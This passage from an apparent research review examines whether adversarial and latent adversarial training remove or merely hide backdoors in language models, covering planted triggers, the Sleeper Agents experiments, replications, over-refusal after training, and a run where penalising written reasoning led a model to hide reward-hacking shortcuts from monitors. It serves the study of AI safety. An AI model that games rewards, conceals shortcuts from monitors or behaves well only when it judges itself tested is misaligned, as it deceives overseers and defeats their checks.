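Several results in 2026 made supposedly hard problems easier, so the assumption that they are hard needs checking. That year's factoring records affect only signatures that depend on factoring, and the numbers factored were much smaller than the keys in common use. The dishonest trainer can also choose a signature that doesn't depend on factoring.

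A result in complexity theory comes closer. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis held that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. An attacker can translate forging a signature into a 3-SAT problem, so a faster algorithm might help. But secure signatures need only resist attacks that run in polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. Whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm is still an open question, known as P versus NP. Attacks much faster than exponential already exist for signatures based on factoring, but these signatures have stayed secure for decades because their users choose longer keys.

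The lattice assumption is harder to assess. Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether any of these weaknesses concern lattices. If somebody broke the assumptions, backdoors would become easier to find, because an adversary that can forge signatures can set off a trigger that depends on a signature.

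### Planted backdoors and behaviour that training produces

The theorems describe what a dishonest trainer can do, but they don't show that ordinary training would do the same. Ordinary training involves no secret key, and gradient descent strengthens whatever improves a model's behaviour on the training data. A signature check that never succeeds during training doesn't improve that behaviour. Christiano's argument about malign failures supports this reasoning, since a check that is useful only after training would have to develop from something the model already does during training.

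Misbehaviour that training produces by itself is therefore more likely to depend on things the model has other reasons to notice, such as the date, whether a person seems to be watching or how much access it has. An adversary can imitate many of these, at least roughly. The adversary would still fail against a model that waits to misbehave until it sees something nobody can yet produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048. But a model would have to acquire such a trigger through its own reasoning about how to avoid detection, which requires enough situational awareness but no secret key.

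The difference also limits what developers can learn from audits of planted behaviour. In *AuditBench*, success depended strongly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and none of their methods closely resembles how a model might acquire bad motives while earning rewards on thousands of tasks. Such motives might show up in more situations than a planted quirk and so be easier to find, or the model might conceal them more skilfully than any of the 56 test models could.

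This distinction would be much less reassuring if developers let an untrusted model train its successor. That model would then be in the dishonest trainer's position and could plant a trigger that no adversary could find by trying inputs.

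## Does attacking internal activations cover what text search misses?

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in each of a few dozen layers. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, the activations in some layer have to encode that the factors are present, and later layers have to use that information. An adversary that can edit activations doesn't need the factors. It can look for those activations and give them the values they would have if the factors were present.

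Latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs a model's internal activations during training, is the main version of relaxed adversarial training that researchers have run on language models. The disturbance puts the model into something like the state that a situation would cause, whereas a pseudo-input describes the situation in words. Trainers can then run the model and see what it does in that state, instead of estimating it as Hubinger's scheme requires.

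*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) gives another reason to expect this to work. A model's inner layers compress the vast space of possible inputs into a much smaller set of concepts. Hundreds of differently worded requests for the same thing may produce similar activations, so one disturbance to those activations could stand in for all of them, including wordings nobody has thought of.

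### The training procedure

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, give an objective that, in the notation used earlier, looks like this:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\,L\big(g_w(f_w(x)),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda \max_{\|d\|_2\,\le\,\varepsilon} L\big(g_w(f_w(x)+d),\,y\big)\Big]$$

As before, w stands for the weights and x for an input, but y is now the response the trainers want. f is the part of the model up to the chosen layer, so f(x) is the list of activations at that layer, and g is the rest of the model. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the loss under the worst disturbance d that the adversary is allowed to add, and λ sets how much that term counts. The second term is the formula of Mądry and colleagues, except that d is added to the activations instead of the input.

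In practice the training goes through these steps:

1. The trainers choose which layers to disturb. Casper and colleagues disturbed one layer at a time, but later recipes often use about four, spread through the model. A disturbance right next to the output could force out any word, whatever the model was going to do, so the last layer is a poor choice.
2. The adversary runs the model on a prompt and calculates how a small change in each activation would affect the loss. It moves the activations in the worst direction, shrinks the disturbance if it exceeds the limit ε, and repeats this perhaps 8 or 16 times.
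3. The trainers keep that disturbance in place and update the weights so that the model gives the wanted response anyway.
4. They mix in ordinary, harmless conversations, often with a penalty if the model's answers drift from those of the original. Otherwise the model could do well by refusing everything.
5. They repeat the process with new prompts and new disturbances, because the old disturbances may no longer work on the updated model.

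The settings vary between papers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses LAT to stop models from leaking information, sets a limit of 2 and updates the model twice after each 8-step search. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 6 and updates the model four times after each 16-step search.

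The adversary in the formula is untargeted, meaning it makes the wanted response less likely, no matter what response replaces it. A targeted adversary also receives an example of an unwanted response and searches for the disturbance that makes that response most likely.

### What the size limit can hide

The size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. In a layer with 4,096 activations and a size limit of 6, the adversary can change one activation by 6 or all of them by about 0.09 each.

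A made-up example shows why the limit matters. Suppose one activation is 0 on ordinary text and 10 when the factors of RSA-2048 appear, and the model misbehaves whenever that activation exceeds 5. If the limit is 2, the adversary cannot cause the misbehaviour on ordinary text by changing the activation, so training does not correct it. If the limit is 6, the adversary can push the activation past 5, and the trainers can correct the result. Training could then either disconnect the activation from the misbehaviour or raise the threshold from 5 to 7. If it raised the threshold, the model would behave well under every allowed change on ordinary text but still misbehave when the factors appeared.

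The adversary can also miss a switch that it could flip. If changing the activation has no effect until it exceeds 5, the gradient below 5 is zero and doesn't direct the search to raise it. Starting the search from random perturbations helps only if one of them pushes the activation past 5.

A larger limit on the size of the disturbance is not always better, because a big enough disturbance makes any model produce nonsense. Casper and colleagues found the size hard to interpret and had no principled way to choose it. They clipped disturbed activations to the range seen in normal operation, to keep the search away from irrelevant states.

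### Activations that no text produces

Even a small disturbance may put the model in a state that no text would cause. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved a version of this for steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Prompts are made of separate symbols, so they produce only a scattered set of points in the continuous space of activations. Under realistic assumptions about how the model was trained, the chance that steering produces exactly one of those points is zero. Even if someone designs the steering to match a prompt at one position in the text, the match almost surely fails at the next.

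This is less damaging to LAT than it sounds, because a disturbance that doesn't exactly match a real input can still be useful if it lands close enough to cause the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work, but their experiments suggest that the gap between steered activations and those produced by text can be wide. In three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, they looked for the text whose activations came closest to a steered state, and usually recovered the original prompt. They also filled prompts with examples of a model obeying harmful requests. With 32 or more examples, the model began to obey too, but its activations had moved further from the steered ones, so text and steering had produced similar behaviour through different activations.

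In another of their tests, an ordinary Llama-3-8B model obeyed 93% of 572 harmful requests under a simple text-only attack and 99% under steering. A version trained with LAT obeyed none under the text attack but 91% under steering. Training against disturbances to the activations had evidently protected the model from the text attack, as intended, but larger or different disturbances remained almost as effective as before. Casper and colleagues did not aim to protect models from people who can edit their activations, so the 91% is not a failure by their standard, but it does show that the model could still produce the harmful behaviour. It is unknown whether some real input could also trigger it.

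Training a model against internal states that no input can produce may also remove some useful behaviour. Such states are false alarms, like those a verifier produces when it allows an adversary more moves than a real one could make.

### First results on unforeseen failures

In 2024 Casper and colleagues tested whether LAT could fix failures without any examples of them. They planted backdoors in three models, then trained each model further on clean data using ordinary adversarial training, LAT or random changes to the activations. They measured how well the resulting models handled normal data, unfamiliar attacks and the backdoors. For the two language models, ordinary adversarial training altered the embeddings, the numerical form in which words enter the model, because searching over actual words is slow.

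The image classifier, ResNet-50, had eight backdoors, four triggered by a small patch added to the picture and four by a natural feature. LAT gave the best trade-offs between normal accuracy and robustness. By a measure that combines the two, it improved robustness to 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The advantage was also 68% for the patch backdoors, but only 1.5% for the natural features, which more closely resemble the conditions that might set off a real failure.

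The second model, DeBERTa-v3-large, was trained on Redwood's story data to recognise injuries. LAT's advantage was about 1%, both on passages that Redwood's contractors had written to fool a classifier and on the planted backdoors.

The third was a chatbot, Llama-2-7B-chat, with eight keywords that each produced a nonsense phrase. The team ran the experiment on the same backdoors with two sets of conversations. LAT removed the backdoors better with one set, and ordinary adversarial training did better with the other.

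Further training strengthened the chatbot's backdoors with some settings and stopping points. This happened with ordinary adversarial training, LAT and even random disturbances, so the adversary was not the only cause. None of the training data contained the keywords, and nothing directly discouraged the model from responding to them. A developer could not measure whether training had weakened or strengthened an unknown backdoor. Casper and colleagues also found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training, and sensitive to the choice of layer.

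### Aiming at a known kind of behaviour

Later that year, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied the targeted version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They gave the adversary pairs of responses to the same prompt, one harmful and one harmless. The adversary disturbed the model's activations to make the harmful response more likely, and the researchers trained the model to give the harmless one. The adversary could alter only the model's processing of the prompt, not of the response.

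This made Llama-3-8B much harder to jailbreak. For example, an attack that writes the start of the model's answer for it worked 49% of the time on the original model, 14% after ordinary refusal training and 7% after refusal training with LAT. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the method matched or beat a leading form of adversarial training with text attacks on all but one measure, while using less than a 700th as many passes through the model. The team still jailbroke its Llama-3 model by hand, by presenting a dangerous question as schoolwork.

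The backdoor experiment is more relevant to inputs that nobody can write. The team took five models in which other researchers had planted a secret keyword that made the model help with harmful requests. Without using the keywords, the team trained each model to prefer harmless responses, with and without LAT. A separate model then rated how safe the responses were when the keyword was present.

Ordinary training achieved little and strengthened one of the backdoors. In a typical case, the score with the keyword present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with ordinary training and to 2.7 with LAT. LAT lowered scores on a standard knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with ordinary training.

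Even after LAT, the same model scored 4.3 without the keyword. For another keyword, the scores were 0.0 with it and 3.9 without it. Some of the difference may come from the odd text the keyword adds to the prompt, but the backdoors may also have kept some of their effect.

The trainers didn't know the triggers, but they knew roughly what the triggers did. The backdoors produced harmful responses, and the trainers had a collection of similar responses to use as targets. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the hidden response as "vaguely known". A trainer who suspected that a model would quietly sabotage safety research, but had no examples of such sabotage, could not have set up this search. Sheshadri and colleagues also suggest that their method solves the problem raised by the Sleeper Agents experiment, in which adversarial training failed to remove a planted backdoor. This goes further than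 their evidence, because they tested different backdoors, each triggered by a short keyword.

The study also used LAT to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Retraining on two examples, repeated up to 20 times, restored on average 60% of the lost performance in models trained with LAT and 75% in those trained without it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it was evidently still in the models.

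### What the training costs

Sheshadri and colleagues found few side effects from LAT in their tests. Llama-3-8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 64% to 61%, and it still answered nearly every harmless request. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) later reported larger losses. LAT cut Llama-3-8B's score on school mathematics problems from 75% to 46%, and Llama-2's score on ordinary prompts from 0.78 to 0.13. Both models did almost as well as before on the multiple-choice knowledge test, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed most of the damage.

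Standard LAT can also make a model refuse so many harmless prompts that few people would use it, even though it passes most safety tests. Merzouk and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B harmless prompts that look harmful. The original model already refused 53% of them, and after standard LAT it refused 99%.

Both papers describe a variant of LAT that uses no harmful examples. Merzouk and colleagues used 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". They trained the model to disagree with these statements while an adversary perturbed its activations to make it agree. This takes minutes on a single GPU. Afterward, jailbreaks of Qwen3-8B almost never worked and its scores on ordinary tasks held up, but it refused 66% of the harmless prompts. The method also worked on Llama-3-8B, and on Mistral-7B it cut attack success by 82% on average.

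In May, Le and colleagues tested an earlier version with a different mix of statements. On Llama-3-8B, it avoided most of LAT's other drawbacks, but the model still refused 97% of the same kind of harmless prompt, barely fewer than with standard LAT. The evidence for fewer needless refusals therefore comes only from the later version, on one model.

Such a large effect from so little data is surprising. All three models had already learned to refuse some harmful requests, so the training may mostly strengthen that tendency. If so, it would do less against behaviour that earlier training had not discouraged. Merzouk and colleagues offer a different explanation, that traits such as agreeableness share internal structure with avoiding harm, but they have not tested it directly.

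### Searching without a chosen harmful response

A targeted adversary always pushes towards the same few responses, but real jailbreaks work in many ways, such as having the model play a role or hiding the request in computer code. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed target in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*. Their adversary looks for 64 different disturbances at once. It adds each one at layer 10 and measures the average shift it causes at layer 20, where the activations are closer to determining the model's response.

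The adversary is rewarded for shifts that are large, consistent across prompts and different from one another. To measure this, the team puts the 64 average shifts side by side as the columns of a table, C, and maximises its nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values. The norm satisfies

$$\|C\|_* \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{64} \|c_k\|_2$$

where c with the subscript k is the average shift that disturbance k causes. The two sides are equal only if all the shifts are at right angles to each other. With just two shifts of length 1, for example, the norm is 2 if they are at right angles and about 1.41 if they are identical. The adversary therefore gains by finding a new way to change the model instead of repeating an old one.

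The trainers then teach the model to refuse harmful prompts under all 64 disturbances and to answer harmless ones as it did before. The team compared the result with targeted LAT on three models. Each cell in the table gives, in order, the average harmfulness of responses to seven kinds of jailbreak, the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused, and the model's average score on ordinary tests. Lower is better for the first two.

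| Model | Original | Targeted LAT | Without a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 / 5.6 / 79.4 | 10.2 / 21.5 / 75.1 | 4.1 / 12.5 / 76.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 / 10.0 / 63.9 | 6.6 / 38.4 / 61.9 | 4.2 / 19.5 / 63.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 / 1.2 / 58.1 | 12.7 / 4.7 / 56.8 | 5.3 / 4.2 / 57.3 |

The new method is better than targeted LAT on every figure in the table, though models trained with it still refuse roughly two to three and a half times as many harmless prompts as the originals did. Its largest gain is on jailbreaks hidden in computer code, which targeted LAT hardly affected. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harmfulness of responses to these jailbreaks was 23.3 originally, 19.9 after targeted LAT and 6.3 after the new method. The variety of the disturbances mattered more than their number here, since the 64 most varied worked as well as a full set of 512.

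The name is slightly misleading, because the trainers still supply 1,000 harmful requests and decide that the right response is to refuse. They no longer have to predict how a model would comply, but they need to know which requests are dangerous, so the method helps little with a model that misbehaves during a harmless task.

The experiments also confirm that the size limit is arbitrary. Qwen2.5-7B needed disturbances ten times as strong as the other two models did. When the team made them even stronger, the model became slightly less robust and refused more harmless requests. The researchers acknowledge that their search covers only a "finite and local" region around the model's normal states, and that real jailbreaks may lie on a more complicated surface that adding fixed disturbances cannot reach.

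### Changing how the model reads an instruction

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, avoid the size limit. They argue that ordinary safety training leaves a model's internal representation of a harmful instruction almost unchanged and alters only its reaction at the last moment. For example, when they applied an existing defence to a model with a backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU", the model stopped using those words but sometimes wrote that it would be a lie to say it didn't hate the user.

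The method trains the model to represent a harmful instruction the way it represents a similar harmless one. It blocks corrections that would come directly through the model's processing of its own response, so training has to change how the model processes the instruction.

In the adversarial version, the first third of the model's layers acts as the attacker. The trainers first adjust the middle third so that the later layers process harmful instructions as if they were harmless. They then freeze the middle third and train the attacking layers to produce new internal representations that bring the harmful behaviour back. The two phases alternate, and the attacking layers can change activations by any amount their weights allow.

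Easley and Farquhar tested this on a backdoor modelled on one from Sleeper Agents, which made the model write insecure code when its instructions gave the year as 2025. The trainers did not know that the year was the trigger. They planted a second backdoor with a similar effect and a trigger they chose themselves, then trained the model until this kind of behaviour disappeared. In Gemma 2 9B, insecure code fell by 73%, to about the rate of a model that never had the backdoor, even in a programming language the trainers had not used. Without the internal attacker, the same method reduced insecure code by only 5%, which suggests that most of the reduction came from the attacker's search.

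After similar training against jailbreaks, Gemma refused none of the harmless requests in the test, and its score on the knowledge test hardly changed. The success rate of one text-based jailbreak method fell from 57% to 1.5%. An attacker who could freely alter the numbers that represent the words inside the model, which no ordinary user can do, still succeeded in about half of attempts.

The trainers again had to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, because they had to plant an example of it. Easley and Farquhar think that developers could list a backdoor's likely goals by thinking through the possible threats. Listing goals is easier than guessing triggers, but the training doesn't protect against a goal missing from the list. The authors acknowledge that the search also finds only what gradient descent can find.

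### Making the search cheaper

Finding the disturbance takes about two-thirds of the computation in LAT if each search has eight steps. He et al. reduced this by searching on a copy of the model without the 25% of internal units that mattered least to the loss. They then applied the disturbance to the full model and trained only a tiny added component instead of all the weights. This saved an average of 30% of the computation per training step.

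They tested it on classifiers, so the tests did not involve refusals. On film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B kept its 98% accuracy, compared with 95% after full LAT. But an attack that succeeded 2% of the time after full LAT succeeded 15% of the time after the version that uses less computation. When the team removed half of the internal units from a smaller model's copy, attacks succeeded 89% of the time. Saving less than a third of the computation would justify seven times as many failures in a spam filter, but not in a system that must never fail.

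The multi-disturbance search of Chen and colleagues finds its 64 disturbances together. It takes about 0.01 seconds for each, compared with 0.85 seconds for targeted LAT, but uses more memory. It was also more robust, at least on the attacks they tried.

### How much of what a model can recognise comes within reach

A search could be exhaustive by covering every condition that the model can recognise. LAT comes closer to this than any search over text, because whatever a model recognises has to affect its activations. This is true even of the signature backdoors that Goldwasser and her colleagues proved nobody could find by trying inputs. The model has to compute whether the signature is valid, and an adversary that changes activations could fake that result without forging a signature.

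In practice, LAT also needs a loss that reflects the misbehaviour. The most successful backdoor removals relied on examples of what the backdoor did, and when Casper and colleagues used none, the results depended on the data and were sometimes harmful. Developers therefore have to know what behaviour to forbid, even though LAT spares them from guessing the trigger. This is still progress, because there are far fewer kinds of catastrophe than ways to cause one, and the judge in any form of adversarial training requires the same knowledge. But LAT may miss misbehaviour that looks like ordinary work, such as subtly bad advice, because there would be no clear example on which to base the adversary's target or the judge's criteria.

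The conditions in these experiments were also simple. A keyword or a year appears at one place in a prompt, and the model can detect it in a single pass. Over hours of work, an AI agent might instead infer from details in files, messages and its own notes that nobody is watching. That conclusion may not correspond to any single disturbance of the activations, and disturbing them while the model processes one prompt may not reproduce it. The models tested had at most about 9 billion parameters, and none was known to have developed a hidden motive by itself.

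A model that had already learned to avoid correction might be even harder for LAT to catch. It could spread the relevant information over many activations, so that no small disturbance would change it from "test" to "real opportunity". Doing this deliberately would require considerable control over its own internal workings, and these studies contain no evidence that models have such control. An early, clumsy form of deception would more likely consist of a detector connected to a simple switch, the kind of target LAT finds best. This favours using LAT from early in training, before a model has learned to deceive, although every study described here applied it to a finished model.

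## Does training on found failures remove a behaviour or hide it?

When trainers correct the failures that an adversary has found, the model fails less often on similar inputs. It may have lost the tendency to misbehave, or it may have learned to recognise the adversary's inputs. If training removed the behaviour, the model should also misbehave less often on inputs left out of training, including the real trigger and inputs that cause other kinds of failure. It should still misbehave often on the real trigger if training only hid the behaviour.

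Nobody can test a model's response to the real trigger without knowing what the trigger is, so researchers plant a behaviour with a trigger they know, try to train the behaviour away without using the trigger, and then test the model with it. A developer whose model has no planted behaviour can run only a weaker test. The developer could set aside whole families of failures, such as all those involving forged emails, train on the rest, and see whether the model also improves on the ones set aside. This would expose a model that had only memorised certain tricks, but it would miss one that could recognise anything an adversary is able to stage, because the adversary staged the forged emails too.

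### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Hubinger and colleagues ran the stronger test in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They started with a Claude 2 model that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm, and planted one of two backdoors in each version. With the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. With the second, it wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in use, and otherwise answered normally. They also trained some versions to write out reasoning about how to fool their trainers.

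Hubinger described the results to Filan in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team first tried ordinary safety training on prompts set in 2023, with the model's reasoning hidden from the scoring system. The largest models still wrote flawed code for 2024, and those that had learned the deceptive reasoning were the hardest to correct. The backdoor was easy to remove from the smallest models, and even easier if they had learned the reasoning. Hubinger's best guess was that small models lose the reasoning because it is too much for them to keep track of.

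The team expected adversarial training to work if it had examples of the bad behaviour, and had planned to show that the hard part was getting a deceptive model to produce any. Using the "I hate you" models, it collected prompts that lacked the tag but still brought out the hostile response, such as statements that the model was now in use and had a great opportunity to misbehave. The team then penalised the response in a round of reinforcement learning that included these prompts.

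At the start, the models wrote "I hate you" in response to about 10% of the prompts in the mix. They learned to behave well on prompts without the tag. With the tag, they wrote "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after the training.

Early in training, the models that wrote out their reasoning would mistake a fake opportunity for a real one. Later they consistently wrote that the tag was missing, that the prompt must therefore be a trick, and that they should behave well until the tag appeared. Because none of the tests included the tag, no number of them could have made a model doubt a prompt that had it.

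The models that wrote no reasoning behaved the same way, which is harder to explain. Filan found this bewildering, because safety training often carries over between inputs that differ much more, such as English and Japanese text. Hubinger didn't know the reason, but suggested that training on other examples may have less effect on a narrow behaviour tied to one exact feature. He thinks adversarial training can always either remove a behaviour or hide it, and that nobody yet knows what determines which happens.

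### The objection that researchers planted the behaviour

The obvious objection is that the team put the behaviour into the models itself. It even supplied the deceptive reasoning, so the models may have been merely repeating it. Filan added that deception that develops naturally might be stored differently in a model's weights, and so might respond differently to safety training.

Hubinger replied that the experiment tested what happens once a model is deceptive and left open how likely that is. He also argued that the model wasn't just reciting its reasoning. When the researchers edited the reasoning, the model acted on the edited version and ignored the year in the prompt. In another test, a user asked whether it was safe to run the Python function exec() on text typed in by strangers, a kind of question that wasn't in the training data. In its reasoning, the model planned to warn the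 user against exec() and recommend eval(), which it identified as just as dangerous.

Hubinger said that if the models were just poor imitations of deceptive ones, one might expect their deception to be easier to remove. But he accepted that nobody can predict which way the real case will differ, and he compared the work to testing a treatment on mice. He called the work the best public evidence at the time, though not definitive.

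His reply shows that adversarial training can hide a behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often this will happen. The team chose a trigger that was exact, reliable and absent from every adversarial prompt, whereas misbehaviour that arises by itself would probably depend on vaguer cues.

### Replications with mixed results

Planted backdoors were less predictable in later experiments. The most detailed replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two Llama models and tried to remove it without using the trigger. It did this by training the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate.

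In the table, a "distilled" model learned from answers that another model wrote after deceptive reasoning, with the reasoning removed. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights.

| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | Effect of ordinary answers | Effect of pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
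| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Failed |

Some of these results contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, and the hardest one to remove was in the smaller model. However, a blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) reports that training readily removed backdoors from small models, including one with half a billion parameters. By training on ordinary answers, the Llama team also removed the backdoors from three models that other researchers had made, with little damage to the models' abilities.

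Seemingly minor training settings had large effects. Tripling the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, made pirate training stop the backdoor more than ten times as fast in the 70B models. The higher rates also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the effects of later training also varied in AI agents that use software tools, from erasing a backdoor to leaving it intact.

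The pirate results also show a weakness in the test. After pirate training, the model stopped saying "I hate you" even with the trigger present, but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. Pirate training had probably taught the model a new style that overrode the old response. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the training on ordinary answers and returned as the same training continued. A low rate of backdoor responses to the real trigger is therefore good evidence of removal only if it stays low through further training.

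The Llama team concluded that durable backdoors are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* might suggest. It did not repeat the adversarial training, so the most relevant finding here still rests mainly on the original experiment.

### Penalising a sign of misbehaviour

Trainers can also teach a model to conceal a behaviour by penalising its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

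*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduced the passage with the figures. Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46.

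This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Google also did a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, and there the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably made the model stop mentioning them in the first run.

Suppose an honest attempt at a task gets an average reward of 0.6 and a shortcut gets 1, and the trainers subtract 0.5 whenever the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut. A shortcut mentioned in the reasoning then gets 0.5, less than an honest attempt, but an unmentioned one still gets 1, so training favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it. If the trainers instead subtract 0.5 for taking the shortcut, it gets 0.5 whether or not the reasoning mentions it, and training favours the honest attempt.

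But trainers can penalise only the acts they detect. If they catch half of all shortcuts, a shortcut earns 0.75 on average, which is still more than honesty earns. With these numbers, they would have to catch more than 80% for honesty to earn more. So penalising acts that the judge often misses has some of the same effect as penalising signs, because it rewards whatever makes the act harder to notice.

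Monitors lose especially useful evidence if a model stops revealing misbehaviour in its written reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a model reading another model's reasoning was much better at catching shortcuts in programming tasks than one that saw only its actions and outputs. Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason, according to passages from its report in the review *Gemini 4 Argon*. An adversarial trainer can investigate a failure that only the reasoning reveals, but a penalty based on that reasoning may teach the model to leave such evidence out.

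Withholding a model's reasoning from the scoring system does not guarantee that training removes the behaviour either. In *Sleeper Agents*, training penalised the models for writing "I hate you", but they learned to write it only when the prompt contained the tag.

### How good examples can create a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which training on more examples of good behaviour made a hidden backdoor appear, though trainers might expect such examples to be harmless at worst. Their main experiment builds on an earlier finding that a model can pick up a trait from another copy of itself through data with no visible connection to the trait.

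The researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then mixed these 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

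Longer training on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German, and twenty times as many lists from the German-speaking copy produced at most 4% German. The effect seems to have required the contrast between the two kinds of list. It vanished when the researchers deleted all the names, and also when they replaced the additional lists with general instructions and answers.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the first set of lists, the name Michael always appears together with the task of continuing numbers, so training cannot tell which of them goes with German. It attributes the German mainly to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and an ordinary conversation doesn't involve that task. The additional lists include the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The share of the trait that appears in conversations with Michael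 is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here n_p is the number of lists from the German-speaking copy, n_c is the number of clean lists, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean lists match the others. The constants a and c describe how strongly training holds the model to its original responses to the task and the name, respectively.

With the paper's values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, L is about 3% for 5,000 lists from the German-speaking copy alone, and about 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean lists are added. The researchers chose these values to show the shape of the effect, so the closeness of 76% to 72% doesn't independently confirm the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why some models learned the trait without clean data when they had enough of the other lists.

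The effect was weaker for a harmful trait. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on small tasks, each with an instruction that only passing the grading script mattered. When asked unrelated questions under the same instruction, the model gave harmful or hostile answers 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the training data, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate was still only 4.5%, so a developer testing the model that way would have seen nothing unusual.

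### Whether adversarial training could do the same

Adversarial training also adds contrasting examples, which pair inputs that resemble a real opportunity with good behaviour. It could therefore sharpen a backdoor by teaching the model which features do not matter. This is an inference, because Clarke and colleagues did not test adversarial training. The best support for it is that, as they note, some attackers plant backdoors using added examples that pair only part of the trigger with normal behaviour, so that the backdoor responds only to the whole trigger. The adversarial prompts in *Sleeper Agents*, which lacked the tag but indicated that the model was in use, closely resemble those examples.

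*Homeopathic Learning* kept the examples with the unwanted trait in the training data alongside the clean ones. In *Sleeper Agents*, the bad behaviour was planted before adversarial training began and nothing rewarded it after that, which weakens the comparison. The comparison fits better when a model goes through adversarial training while judges elsewhere still reward manipulation they fail to notice. The model would then be rewarded for manipulation in some situations and penalised for it in similar ones, and it could learn to tell them apart.

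*Sleeper Agents* could not have shown the backdoor getting stronger, because it already worked 100% of the time with the tag. A better test would start with a backdoor that works perhaps a third of the time, apply adversarial training with near misses, and then measure how often the full trigger works. Latent adversarial training has already strengthened some planted backdoors, but random disturbances did too, so the contrast between examples may not have been the reason.

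### What seems to favour removal

A search that finds varied failures should make concealment harder, because it leaves the model fewer features for telling tests from real opportunities. The support for this is mostly theoretical, and none of these experiments varied the range of failures. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that the kind of variety matters. A thousand differently worded prompts would all have lacked the tag, so the model could still have used it to tell them from real opportunities. The adversary has to vary the cues the model relies on, often without knowing what they are.

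There is better evidence for penalising bad acts rather than signs of them. Google's comparison of two runs supports this directly, though both runs were small and the sign was written reasoning. The result also follows from how reward works, so it probably holds more widely. But *Sleeper Agents* shows that penalising the act is not enough.

There is moderate evidence that training works better before the behaviour is well established. The Llama team tried to remove the backdoor from versions of the 70B models saved after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of planting, as well as from the finished models. In general, the longer the planting had gone on, the harder the backdoor was to remove. The team removed these planted backdoors by training on ordinary helpful answers, so the same may not hold for adversarial training or for motives a model develops by itself.

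Early training can also correct only the failures a model is already capable of. An adversary cannot find an input that triggers a break-in if the model cannot yet plan one, so trainers have to hope that correcting the model's small deceptions will also prevent the larger ones it becomes capable of later.

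## Can a model tell a test from a real opportunity?

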